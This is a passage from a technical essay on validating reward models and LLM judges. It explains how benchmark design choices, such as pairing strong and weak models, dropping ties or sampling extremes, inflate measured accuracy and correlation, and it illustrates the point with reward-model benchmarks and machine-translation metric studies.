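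Errors on the very closest pairs do little harm here too. In Landesberg's example, four answers have gold scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The order of the last three hardly matters as long as the judge picks the first. A random choice averages 0.74, so perfect selection gains 0.16, and this gain depends on the three pairs that compare the best answer with each of the others, with gaps of about 0.2. In a test set whose scores run from 0 to 1, those pairs could easily count as close and unimportant. Whether a gap is small depends on the spread of scores among the responses the reward model has to choose from.

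Errors on close pairs matter less when ranking texts or systems that differ widely, as Brocai and Becker argue, because each item takes part in many comparisons and random errors cancel. Landesberg is right that they matter more in best-of-n, where one set of scores settles each choice and no later comparison can correct it. In that study, a judge with an overall correlation of 0.47 captured only 21% of the possible gain. Leaderboards of nearly equal systems also depend on close pairs, as the ROUGE results show and Brocai and Becker concede.

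Training is harder to classify because the damage from an error depends on both the policy and the gap. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyzes simplified policies and finds that a wrong score is usually harmless if it lies below the policy's current average reward, since training makes such responses less likely. Errors on responses the policy rarely produces also have little effect. But if the policy often produces a poor response that scores above average, training can stall around it, even when the best response scores higher.

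The paper uses this to define an adjusted accuracy that doesn't count a misordered pair as an error if the worse response scores below the policy's average. With 13 reward models and four small language models, adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4. A team validating a reward model for training therefore can't rely on any known weighting of the pairs, and the best option is to test the reward model on the policy's own outputs.

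Some comparisons also matter more than their frequency suggests. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives two examples, harmful versus acceptable responses in safety and correct solutions versus plausible near-misses in reasoning. A validation for either purpose should report those pairs separately, even if they are rare in the target population.

### Responses that are equally good

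Many pairs have no gap in gold score. In the training runs of *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy generated eight answers to each prompt, and in 57% of these groups the answers were all correct or all incorrect. If correctness is the gold score, every pair in such a group is a tie.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses. One of the paper's prompts asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Six of the candidate answers are correct, including Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. The reward model Skywork V1 gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It ranked Farah below Jack Sock, a wrong answer that scored −18.8.

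Ordinary pairwise accuracy covers only pairs in which one response is better, so it can detect the error with Sock but not the one with Djokovic and Farah. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore propose two measures that treat a difference in scores as a tie if it falls within a set tolerance. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better response scores higher by more than the tolerance. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within the tolerance of each other.

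A reward model can have perfect accuracy and still be highly oversensitive. Suppose responses fall into distinct quality levels, each level adds one point to the proxy score, and irrelevant features such as style shift the score by up to half a point in either direction. The better response always scores higher, but two equally good responses almost never receive the same score. Treating scores within some tolerance of each other as tied helps only partly. If the shifts are spread evenly over that range, the average of discriminative ability (between neighboring levels) and specificity peaks at 5/6, when the tolerance is two-thirds of a point.

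On the part of RewardBench 2 with several correct answers per prompt, four widely used reward models had a discriminative ability of 93% to 99% but a specificity of only 35% to 45%, using a tolerance of 10% of the spread of scores for each prompt. The calculation treats all correct answers as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad, so some of the apparent oversensitivity may reflect real differences in quality.

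Oversensitivity matters because a policy can learn whatever feature separates the tied responses. In one experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on preference pairs. In 80% of the pairs, the preferred response was the one that followed instructions better. In the other 20%, both responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained with this reward model at first followed instructions better, but then filled its answers with hedges and became less accurate. To address this, the researchers estimated how uncertain each score was, grouped responses whose scores they couldn't reliably separate, and gave every response in a group the same reward. This largely prevented the decline.

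They also tried the remedy with the four public reward models, in 24 comparisons on one base language model. It improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons and never worsened them by that much. This threshold is lenient, however, with only three runs per setting. In one comparison, a single failed run lowered the average score on a mathematics test from 51.6 to 33.4, but it also made the standard deviation so large that the drop didn't count as a loss.

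Removing distinctions can also slow training. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model trains a policy very slowly if it barely separates the policy's likely outputs, even if it orders them perfectly. This fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that ratings with fewer ties gave better training results. Viswanathan and colleagues accept that a policy needs differences in reward to learn from, but argue that only differences between responses of unequal quality are useful. To show whether a reward model's distinctions reflect quality, a validation set needs some pairs that experts consider equally good as well as pairs with a known winner.

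### Reporting accuracy by gap

A table or curve of accuracy at each gap can serve all these uses, which a single accuracy figure can't. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy this way for a reward model in robotics. The model scores a robot arm's progress on a task from two camera images and a written goal. A simulator calculates the exact reward for each state, so the gap is known for every pair.

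With each task's rewards normalized to a common scale, accuracy exceeded 80% for gaps between 0.06 and 0.7 but fell for larger gaps, a drop that an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. Under the normal model, accuracy can only rise with the gap, so the drop points to a specific fault. Krack and colleagues trace it to the way they collected data. Once the robot had solved a task, it switched to random movements, and the reward could fall sharply while the scene looked almost the same. For example, the reward model can't identify the exact frame in which an object slips from the gripper.

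The curve doesn't show whether the reward model is oversensitive, because Krack and colleagues left out pairs whose rewards differed by less than 0.01 and trained only on pairs with unequal rewards. Another of their tests suggests that it is. Pairwise accuracy was 51% on closing a drawer, a task absent from the training data, compared with 93% on the training tasks. They attribute the drop to the exact reward for this task, which is mostly all or nothing. It is almost always zero during random movements, but the reward model still gives those movements graded scores.

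The model's ranking of successive states also had a much lower rank correlation with the exact reward in random movements, where the rewards stay low and close together, than in expert movements. A robot that learns from scratch begins with random movements, so validating on expert demonstrations alone would test the model only on the easier cases.

Readers can use a curve like this to estimate accuracy in their own target population. They multiply the accuracy at each gap by the share of pairs there with that gap, then add up the results. The estimate is sound only if pairs with the same gap are as hard in the target population as in the one used to measure the curve, and the robot's large gaps show that this isn't guaranteed.

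The method also requires a gold score for each response, but many preference data sets contain only one vote per pair, which doesn't show how large the gap is. Brocai and Becker recommend collecting rankings instead of pairs wherever possible. Where that is too expensive, raters could judge how close two responses are, or researchers could treat disagreement between raters as a sign of a small gap. But raters may not be able to judge closeness reliably, and Brocai and Becker know of no systematic study of how well disagreement tracks the gap.

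## Choosing the responses and pairs to label

Once a team knows its target population, the simplest sound test set is a random sample from it. But random pairs are hard to label because people often disagree about close ones, so the builders of the best-known reward-model benchmarks mostly look for pairs with a clear winner. Most ways of finding such pairs remove the close ones, which raises the measured agreement.

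### Where extremes enter a test set

An easy way to get a clear winner is to take one response from a strong language model and one from a weak model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in three subsets, which supply 290 of the 358 pairs in its Chat section. One subset pairs GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B, a small and much weaker model, and the other two pair 70-billion-parameter models with smaller or older ones.

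The other 68 pairs each contain two answers with very different ratings. They come from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with answers rated by a language model. Lambert and colleagues paired answers rated 10 with answers rated 1, and answers rated 9 with answers rated 2 to 5.

Under the normal model from the previous section, a reward model with a population correlation of 0.5 orders 67% of random pairs correctly. A margin rule that keeps only pairs with a gap above two standard deviations, which are 16% of all pairs, raises its accuracy to 85%.

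Of the 20 best open models in the paper, 18 scored above 90% on Chat. Scores that close to the ceiling are little help in judging which reward model is better. SOLAR-10.7B had the lowest Chat score of the 20, at 81.6%, but the second-highest score on the Chat Hard section.

On Chat Hard, the same 20 models scored between 47% and 77%. Smaller gaps in quality explain only part of this drop. Starling-RM-34B correctly ordered 92% of the section's 37 MT-Bench pairs, which have similar ratings (7 or 8 against 5 or 6). It got only 31% right, well below chance, on a subset in which the worse response is a good answer to a slightly different prompt. The responses in those pairs aren't close in quality, but other researchers had built the subset to fool LLM judges, so it selects for errors.

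The coding pairs in RewardBench also show that similar texts can differ greatly in quality. Many consist of a correct program and a buggy one that differ by one or two tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The gap in correctness is as large as it can be, but the pair may still be hard for a reward model to rank correctly.

Builders can also add responses that they have deliberately made bad, like the unhelpful fifth response that raised GPT-5's pairwise accuracy in Landesberg's data. In the Focus section of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had a language model alter each prompt slightly and used answers to the altered prompts as the wrong responses. For a question about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, a wrong response describes the environmental effects instead. The top-ranked reward model scored 98.4% on this section, but 77.6% in mathematics and 66.3%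 on following precise instructions, where the wrong responses were ordinary failures. The sections test different skills, so the origin of the errors may not be the only reason for the gap.

Dropping ties removes the closest pairs. If voters call the closest quarter of all pairs a tie, a reward model that orders 67% of all pairs correctly scores 71% on the rest. The higher figure may be the right one if ties don't matter in use, but readers need to know the share of pairs dropped to compare it with a figure from another data set.

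Dropping items on which annotators disagree has a similar effect, but it also removes wrong labels. For their factuality section, Malik and colleagues asked two language models whether each response was accurate and kept the label only if the two agreed. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it probably also removes many of the responses that are hardest to judge. Those responses would be especially useful for testing an LLM judge that resembles the two models used as a filter.

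Lambert and colleagues had good reason to want clear winners. Annotators disagreed so often in earlier preference data sets that accuracy could not exceed 60% to 70%, which made it hard to tell a reward model's errors from labeling errors. With verified winners, a perfect reward model can score 100%. But the resulting accuracy describes performance on clear cases, which may be much less common in the target population.

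### How later benchmarks changed the design

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) criticized tests that pair responses from strong and weak models. A reward model can pass such a test by recognizing the stronger model's style, and the test doesn't show whether it notices small changes in content. In one example, a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct version 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake.

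For about four-fifths of their prompts, Liu and colleagues therefore generated both responses with GPT-4o. For mathematics and coding, they sampled several answers to each prompt and kept one right and one wrong. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own correct answers. Human annotators checked both versions, and the researchers dropped the prompt if either check failed, which left fewer than 200 of 519. For the remaining prompts, all harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored 8-billion-parameter model wrote the harmful answers.

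They also produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one gives nine results per prompt. When the wrong response had the more elaborate style, even a leading reward model preferred the right response only 46.6% of the time.

Frick and colleagues also objected to deliberately flawed responses, because whoever inserts the errors also decides what they look like. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains only errors that language models made unprompted. For the human votes, they chose 20 strong models, most already trained on human preferences, because they expected these to be harder to tell apart. That narrows the range of quality, but they also left out tied votes, which widens the gaps again.

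| Benchmark | Strong model against weak | Deliberately flawed responses | Large rating margins | Cases dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues | Most chat pairs | Buggy code, answers to other prompts | Some chat pairs | Pairs without a verified winner |
| RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues | Harmful requests only | Inserted factual errors, needless refusals | None | Prompts that failed a check |
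| RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues | None by design | Subtle factual errors, answers to other prompts | None | Factuality labels on which two judges disagreed |
| PPE, by Frick and colleagues | None | None | None | Tied votes, most prompts with under 10% or over 90% correct answers |

The reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scored 97.3% on the Reasoning section of RewardBench, which pairs correct code with buggy code and reference solutions with wrong answers from a language model. In PPE, where both responses come from the same language model, it scored 71% on a mathematics benchmark and 54% on a coding benchmark. The prompts also differ, so we can't attribute the whole difference to how the pairs were made. Still, the RewardBench score was a poor predictor of how well ArmoRM chooses among several programs written by one model.

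A benchmark's format alone can also lower scores. Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. RewardBench 2 usually has three wrong responses per prompt instead of one, which creates more chances for a wrong response to score highest. If the scores of right and wrong responses follow normal distributions with the same spread, a reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly picks the right response out of four about 78% of the time. Up to 12 of the 20 points could therefore come from the format rather than from harder pairs.

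### Sixteen test designs on the same reward models

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared test designs in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They built 16 test sets from mathematics problems, scored 14 reward models on each, and checked which test sets' scores best tracked a measure of overoptimization. In overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues traced, the proxy score keeps rising under selection while the gold score lags behind or falls.

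To measure overoptimization, the researchers generated 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems and applied best-of-n selection with increasing n. They fitted one curve to the gold scores of the selected answers and another to the proxy scores. They then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the gold curve, which gives zero if the curves coincide. They did this for two policies, using two gold scores for each: whether the answer was correct, and the score from the strongest reward model available. Each test design therefore has four values of r², the share of the variation in overoptimization between reward models that the test scores explain.

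| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from unaligned GPT-4 | 0.01–0.03 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from unaligned GPT-4 | 0.11–0.18 |
| One written by a person | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.22–0.25 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.60–0.82 |
| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.07–0.21 |
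| The same solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.74–0.92 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.84–0.94 |

The design in the top row comes from the mathematics part of RewardBench ("unaligned" means GPT-4 had not yet been trained on human preferences) and explained almost none of the variation. The design in the bottom row explained most of the variation. It counts a prompt as a success only if all three correct solutions score higher than all three incorrect ones. When Kim and colleagues instead averaged the nine pairwise results for the same responses, r² was 0.71 to 0.89.

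Every design in the table compares correct solutions with incorrect ones. If correctness is the gold score, the gap is always the same, so the top row is not evidence against test sets with a wide range of quality. Kim and colleagues attribute that row's result to differences in length and style. The human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and often skipped steps, while the GPT-4o versions averaged 407 tokens and explained each step. The unaligned GPT-4 answers were long too. A reward model's result on such pairs depends partly on whether it scores short or long answers higher, regardless of how well it judges the mathematics.

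The rewritten solutions support this explanation. GPT-4o changed how the correct solution was presented, and r² rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.60 when the incorrect answers came from randomly chosen models. A wide range of quality inflates agreement even if length and style are balanced, so a validation team has to check both the range of quality and the balance of length and style.

With only 14 reward models, each r² is uncertain. An observed value of 0.03 is compatible with a true value of up to about 0.4, and an observed 0.84 with a true value from about 0.57 to 0.95. The two ends of the table still differ by more than chance would explain. Each r² also depends on how much the 14 reward models vary in quality, for the same reason that a correlation depends on the spread of the responses. Another group of reward models could give higher or lower values for every design.

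Using several responses per prompt seems to help mainly when the responses really differ. Three styles of one answer gave poor results, while three answers from different models gave good ones. Kim and colleagues applied the three-against-three design to coding and safety, with nine reward models. In coding, the design's scores tracked best-of-16 results more closely than those of RewardBench or RM-Bench. In safety, the rank correlation was above 0.6, but r² was not significant. They also warn against choosing a design only for its fit to overoptimization, because the designs that fit it best did not best match results after reinforcement learning.

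For tasks with graded quality, drawing responses from many models could again pair strong models with weak ones, a risk these experiments couldn't reveal. A team can avoid this problem by using models of similar strength, or by reporting accuracy for each size of quality gap.

### Pairs on which reward models disagree

A test set can also be weighted toward the hardest cases. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) selected the pairs of responses on which two reward models disagreed most. They rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then measured disagreement by comparing how strongly each model preferred one response to the other.

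They compared ten reward models and selected ten response pairs for each of the 45 pairings of models. This required 450 gold labels, whereas labeling every pair in their pool of 1,000 prompts with five responses each would have required 10,000. Claude Sonnet 4 supplied the labels. On 200 of the selected pairs, its labels matched the majority vote of three researchers 94.5% of the time.

Labeling only pairs on which reward models disagree saves work if the aim is to rank the models, because pairs on which two models agree can't show which is better. In five repetitions with new prompts and responses, the ranking hardly changed. It varied much more when Luo and colleagues picked the same number of pairs at random.

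The reward models agreed with Claude on between 24.9% and 91.6% of the selected pairs that involved them, and these ten accuracy figures average almost exactly 50%. The average is near 50% because the pairs were selected for the largest differences in preference, which usually arise when two reward models prefer opposite responses. Each such pair adds one success and one failure. The figures are therefore close to how often each model is right when it disagrees with another, and most of them are far below ordinary pairwise accuracy.

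Suppose two reward models agree on 80% of all pairs and are right on 85% of those. On the other 20%, the first reward model is right 30% of the time and the second 70%. Their accuracies on all pairs are 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 30% = 74% and 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 70% = 82%. Measured only on the disputed pairs, their accuracies would be 30% and 70%, which would make the first reward model look worse than chance even though it is right on 74% of all pairs.

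Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with 24.9%, has the highest score in the RewardBench 2 results, 84.1%. Luo and colleagues suggest that fixed benchmarks overestimate how well it handles new cases. That may be true, but the two results don't contradict each other, because a reward model can be right on most pairs and still be wrong on most of the pairs where disagreement is strongest.

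The scaling may also affect the ranking. A single extreme score widens a reward model's range, so scaling squeezes its other scores together and makes its preferences look weak. The selected pairs will then mostly be ones on which the other reward model has a strong preference. The method also won't select a pair if both reward models prefer the wrong response about equally strongly.

No later calculation can turn these results into ordinary accuracy, because the rule selects only the pairs with the largest differences in preference. To estimate ordinary accuracy, the team could label a random sample of disputed pairs and another of agreed pairs. They would then multiply the accuracy on each sample by that group's share of the target population and add the results, as in the 80/20 example.

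### Sampling extremes and weighting back

To estimate the correlation between reward model scores and ground truth, a team can divide the responses into groups, called strata, and label a random sample from each. It can sample some strata more heavily than others, as long as it records every response's chance of selection. It then weights each labeled response by one divided by that chance, which is the number of responses it represents.

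Suppose a reward model has scored 10,000 responses and the team can collect gold labels for 600 of them. To examine both ends of the score range closely, the team labels 200 responses from the top tenth by proxy score, 200 from the middle 80% and 200 from the bottom tenth.

| Stratum by proxy score | Responses | Labels | Chance of selection | Weight | Average squared proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
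| Top tenth | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 5 | 3.25 |
| Middle 80% | 8,000 | 200 | 2.5% | 40 | 0.44 |
| Bottom tenth | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 5 | 3.25 |

The last column assumes that both scores are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their population correlation is 0.5. Without weights, each stratum counts equally, so the variance of the proxy score is (3.25 + 0.44 + 3.25) / 3 = 2.31. The covariance is 0.5 × 2.31 = 1.16, and the variance of the gold score is 0.75 + 0.25 × 2.31 = 1.33. The correlation is therefore 1.16 / √(2.31 × 1.33) = 0.66.

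With the weights, the variance of the proxy score is (5 × 3.25 + 40 × 0.44 + 5 × 3.25) / 50 = 1.00. The covariance becomes 0.50 and the variance of the gold score 1.00, so the correlation is 0.50 again. With real data, the team uses the weights in every average, including the means:

weighted correlation = Σw(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σw(x − x̄)² × Σw(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is the proxy score, y is the gold score, w is the weight, and x̄ and ȳ are the weighted means. The individual result will vary around 0.50 by chance, with a standard error of about 0.03.

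The weights depend only on how the team drew the sample, so the method works without a linear relation or normal scores, but it requires every response to have some chance of selection. Feldt's two groups of 27% leave out the middle entirely, so weighting can't correct for the omission.

Pairwise accuracy also needs weights. Each pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights, so it is 1,600 if both responses come from the middle, 200 if one does, and 25 if neither does. If the reward model will choose among answers to the same prompt, the team should form the strata within each prompt, for example by labeling the highest-scoring answer and one of the others at random.

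Weighting increases variance. If the relation is linear, the unweighted slope of the gold score on the proxy score is as precise in this design as a slope from about 1,390 random labels, because the extremes carry so much information. Weighting gives most of the influence back to the middle, so the weighted slope is only as precise as one from about 580 random labels. The weighted correlation is as precise as one from about 570 random labels, which is only slightly worse than a random sample of 600. An estimate of the average gold score loses more precision and is equivalent to one from only about 350 random labels.

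A different allocation can remove the loss. With about 115 labels from each end and 370 from the middle, the weighted correlation would be as precise as one from about 780 random labels. Each end would have fewer labels, but still almost twice the 60 expected from a random sample of 600. Each label in the middle represents many responses, so it makes sense to check those labels at least as carefully as the ones at the ends.

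Contreras (2026) openly reports a sample like this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Three LLM judges rated 2,500 responses from 25 language models on five traits, including how guarded and how wordy they were. Human ratings were expensive, so 151 people rated only 300 of the responses. To cover the full range, Contreras divided the judge scores into thirds and drew the 300 responses from combinations of model family, trait and score third.

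The paper warns that this widened the range of scores and that the agreement between people and judges on the 300 responses applies only to that subset. For guardedness, the correlation between the 25 models' average human and judge ratings was 0.78 on the subset, but 0.63 when the judge averages covered all 2,500 responses.

Sampling alone may not explain this difference. For the higher figure, people and judges rated the same responses, about 12 per model. If a model happened to give unusually guarded answers in that small set, both averages went up together. For the lower figure, the human average came from the same few responses, but the judge average came from 100 per model. Both correlations are also imprecise because there were only 25 models. For the other four traits, the subset figures were between 0.00 and 0.13 higher.

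Drawing equal numbers of responses from each third doesn't widen the range, because each third already holds a third of the population. The range widens if tied scores make the thirds unequal, or if the design oversamples rare combinations, such as very guarded answers from a model family that seldom gives them. If each response's chance of selection is recorded, Contreras or a reader could reweight the 300 human ratings to estimate the agreement for all 2,500 responses.

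## Auditing a correlation that has already been reported

Someone choosing a reward model may have only the correlation its developers reported. If the developers also released the individual scores, labeled by prompt, a reader can find out how much of the correlation comes from the choice of cases. The audit has five steps: plotting the scores, reporting the spread of the gold scores, separating the extreme cases, comparing equal-sized windows across the range, and splitting the correlation into between-prompt and within-prompt parts.

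Research on translation metrics shows why these steps are necessary. Since 2007, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has held an annual competition for automatic metrics. For each language pair, the organizers correlate each metric's average scores for the translation systems with the systems' average human ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined the 2019 results and found that some high correlations depended on one or two unusually bad systems.

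### Plotting the scores and reporting their spread

YiSi-2 is a metric that compares a translation with the source text instead of with a human translation. On English-to-German translations, its scores for 22 systems correlated at 0.92 with human scores. But two of the systems were far worse than the rest, and YiSi-2 gave the worst one a low score. Among the other 20 systems, the correlation was −0.01.

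The problem is easy to see in a scatter plot of the scores. Mathur and colleagues recommend one for every language pair, because very different patterns can have the same correlation. For a reward model, it helps to color the points by prompt and by the language model that wrote the response. Separate clusters, a bend in the middle or many points at the same proxy score are signs that a single coefficient describes the data badly.

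The auditor should then report the standard deviation of the gold scores in the test sample and in the target population, since the selection formula uses their ratio to predict the inflation. A histogram is useful too, because a standard deviation doesn't show whether the spread comes from two outliers or an even mix of good and bad responses. If the reward model will choose among answers to the same prompt, the standard deviation within prompts matters most.

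### Separating the extreme cases

Mathur and colleagues identified outlier systems using the median absolute deviation (MAD). They took the distance between each system's human score and the median score, then multiplied the median of these distances by 1.483, which makes the MAD equal to the standard deviation if the scores are normally distributed. They removed every system more than 2.5 MADs from the median.

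The standard deviation would work poorly here because the outliers inflate it. Two equally bad systems out of eleven can't lie more than about two standard deviations below the mean, however bad they are, so a cut-off of 2.5 would never remove them. Mathur and colleagues also looked for outliers only in the human scores. If a system stands out because the metric and the human raters disagree about it, the metric may be wrong, and removing the system would hide the error.

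| Translation direction | Systems removed | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2 of 22 | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–German | 2 of 22 | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | 2 of 22 | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English–Kazakh | 2 of 11 | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English–Finnish | 1 of 12 | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gujarati–English | 1 of 11 | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |
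| English–Russian | 1 of 12 | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

BLEU, the most widely used metric at the time, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. ESIM is a trained neural network. On English–German, BLEU's correlation with human judgments is only 0.02 lower than ESIM's when all systems are included, but 0.12 lower without the two outliers.

A wider spread can explain only some of these changes. BLEU's rise from 0.58 to 0.85 on English–Kazakh fits a linear relation if the two outliers multiply the standard deviation of the human scores by 2.3. But under a linear relation, no increase in spread can raise a correlation of zero. YiSi-2's 0.92 on English–German therefore seems to show only that it gives a very bad system a low score. Only 20 other systems remain, so its true correlation among them could still be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.43.

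Removing outliers can also raise a correlation. On Gujarati–English, most metrics scored the worst system too high, so excluding that system hides a real error. Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers before calculating the correlation, but this case shows why it is better to report the correlation both with and without them. Which figure applies depends on whether such bad systems belong to the target population.

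The MAD rule works when extremes are few and isolated but fails when they make up much of the sample. In the toy set of eight responses, the median gold score is 6.5 and the MAD is 2.97, so the rule keeps even the worst response, which is only 1.9 MADs below the median. In a sample of the top and bottom tenths, the rule would remove only responses more than six standard deviations from the median. For such samples, the auditor should group the responses by origin, for example deliberately damaged answers or answers from a much weaker model, and recalculate the correlation leaving out one group at a time.

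Very bad responses may not follow the same relation between judge scores and gold scores as ordinary ones. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fitted a curve that converts a judge's scores into gold scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The curve was right on average for three other sets of ordinary responses, but it overestimated a set of deliberately unhelpful ones by 0.31. A correlation that pools both kinds of response doesn't describe either relation properly.

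WMT has since moved away from the Pearson correlation for comparing systems. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), an official measure in 2024 and 2025 was soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for how clearly the scores separate each pair of systems. One outlier among 22 systems appears in only 21 of the 231 pairs, so it can't dominate the result as it can in a Pearson correlation, though it still adds 21 easy pairs.

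### Comparing windows of equal size

The 2019 competition organizers also checked whether metrics work on strong systems by narrowing the comparison step by step from all systems to the best four. For 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell toward zero or below, which seemed to show that metrics can't judge good translations.

Mathur and colleagues argue that these results don't support that conclusion. If metrics failed on strong systems, the correlation should have fallen in the four language pairs where the best systems came close to human translators. It fell in two of them, stayed level in English–Russian and rose in English–Chinese. It also fell in English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

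They then moved a window of four systems along the ranking from worst to best. On German–English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, even though the two windows share three systems.

Chance alone can produce such swings. If two sets of scores are unrelated and at least one is normally distributed, every Pearson correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely in a sample of four. A correlation beyond ±0.7 then occurs 30% of the time, compared with 5% in a sample of eight. A low correlation among the best four systems therefore does not prove that a metric fails on strong systems. Mathur and colleagues found no consistent trend with quality in larger windows either, but they consider the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair too few to settle the question.

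Teams that validate reward models usually have many more cases. An observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.47 in a window of 100 responses, and from about 0.21 to 0.39 in a window of 400.

The windows must also cover the same width of gold scores. In 2019, Maxime Peyrard concluded that summarization metrics disagree about high-scoring summaries. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiment with three windows of equal width, using several hundred generated summaries per document. On one data set, BERTScore, a neural metric, and ROUGE-2 had a Kendall correlation of 0.66 over the full range. The correlation was only 0.24 in the bottom third of the range, 0.38 in the middle third and 0.33 in the top third, so the disagreement wasn't limited to high-scoring summaries. The experiment compared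 metrics with each other, so it doesn't show how well either one matches human ratings.

Windows with equal numbers of cases can mislead if their widths differ. Suppose a reward model has a correlation of 0.5 with the gold score and is equally accurate across the whole range, and an auditor divides the responses into tenths by gold score. If the scores are normally distributed, the top tenth covers a much wider range than a tenth near the middle. The correlation will be 0.23 in the top tenth and only 0.04 in the middle, so the reward model will seem to fail on responses of middling quality. The auditor should use windows of equal width and, if possible, draw the same number of responses at random from each.

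Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, collected human judgments of 25 strong summarization systems and measured how well automatic metrics correlated with those judgments as they narrowed the set to the best systems. Across all 25 systems, and in a data set from 2008, the correlations fell as the set shrank, and some became negative. But among the 11 extractive systems, which copy sentences from the article, the correlations of the ROUGE metrics rose. Among the 14 abstractive systems, which write their own sentences, ROUGE-2's correlation stayed high. The fall across all 25 may therefore come partly from mixing the two types. The groups were too small for significance tests.

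Deutsch, Dror and Roth selected pairs of systems by the difference in their metric scores. This grouping suits readers of research papers, who see the difference in two systems' metric scores but not the difference in their quality. In one data set, BERTScore's Kendall correlation with human judgments was 0.77 for all pairs but 0.42 for the fifth of pairs with the closest scores. If there were no ties, pairwise accuracy would fall from about 88% to 71%. ROUGE's correlation for all pairs was 0.45 in one data set and 0.73 in the other, but for pairs less than half a ROUGE point apart it was 0.08 and 0.0.

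These estimates are imprecise as well. The data set with 16 systems has 120 pairs, so its closest fifth contains only 24, and there may not be enough human judgments to tell which system in a close pair is better. Deutsch and colleagues still consider selecting close pairs more principled than removing outliers, because it matches the comparisons researchers actually make. That is a good reason to select close pairs when an improvement is likely to be small, but errors on distant pairs do more harm when the aim is to rank items of widely varying quality.

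### Splitting the correlation by prompt

A high correlation can also come from differences between prompts. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to an easy prompt and two to a hard one. The easy prompt's answers have gold scores of 8 and 9, and the reward model gives them 9 and 8. The hard prompt's answers have gold scores of 4 and 5, and the reward model gives them 5 and 4. The correlation over all four answers is 0.88, yet the reward model scores the worse answer higher for both prompts.

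To find the within-prompt correlation, subtract each prompt's average from both scores and correlate what is left. In this example, the result is −1.

Translation researchers have switched between these two approaches. *Ties Matter* (2023) reports that WMT traditionally calculated a separate correlation for each source segment and averaged the results. In 2021 it pooled all translations instead. In 2022 it used both methods, plus a third that groups translations by system.

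*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes a "sentinel" metric that reads only the source text, so it gives every translation of a segment the same score. Its scores can still correlate with human ratings in pooled data because some texts are harder to translate than others. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) notes that sentinel metrics have shown that pooled comparisons may be unfair. The same check would work for reward models. An auditor could train a small model to predict the gold score from the prompt alone, then measure how well its predictions correlate with the gold scores.

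Landesberg's study of best-of-n selection shows how large the between-prompt part can be. The study used 5,000 prompts, each with four similar answers. Two answers came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the gold scores over all answers (the global correlation), but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27.

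The variance shares explain the difference. Let B and W be the shares of variance between and within prompts, with subscripts p for the proxy score and g for the gold score. If r_b is the correlation between the prompt averages and r_w is the within-prompt correlation, then:

global correlation = r_b √(B_p B_g) + r_w √(W_p W_g)

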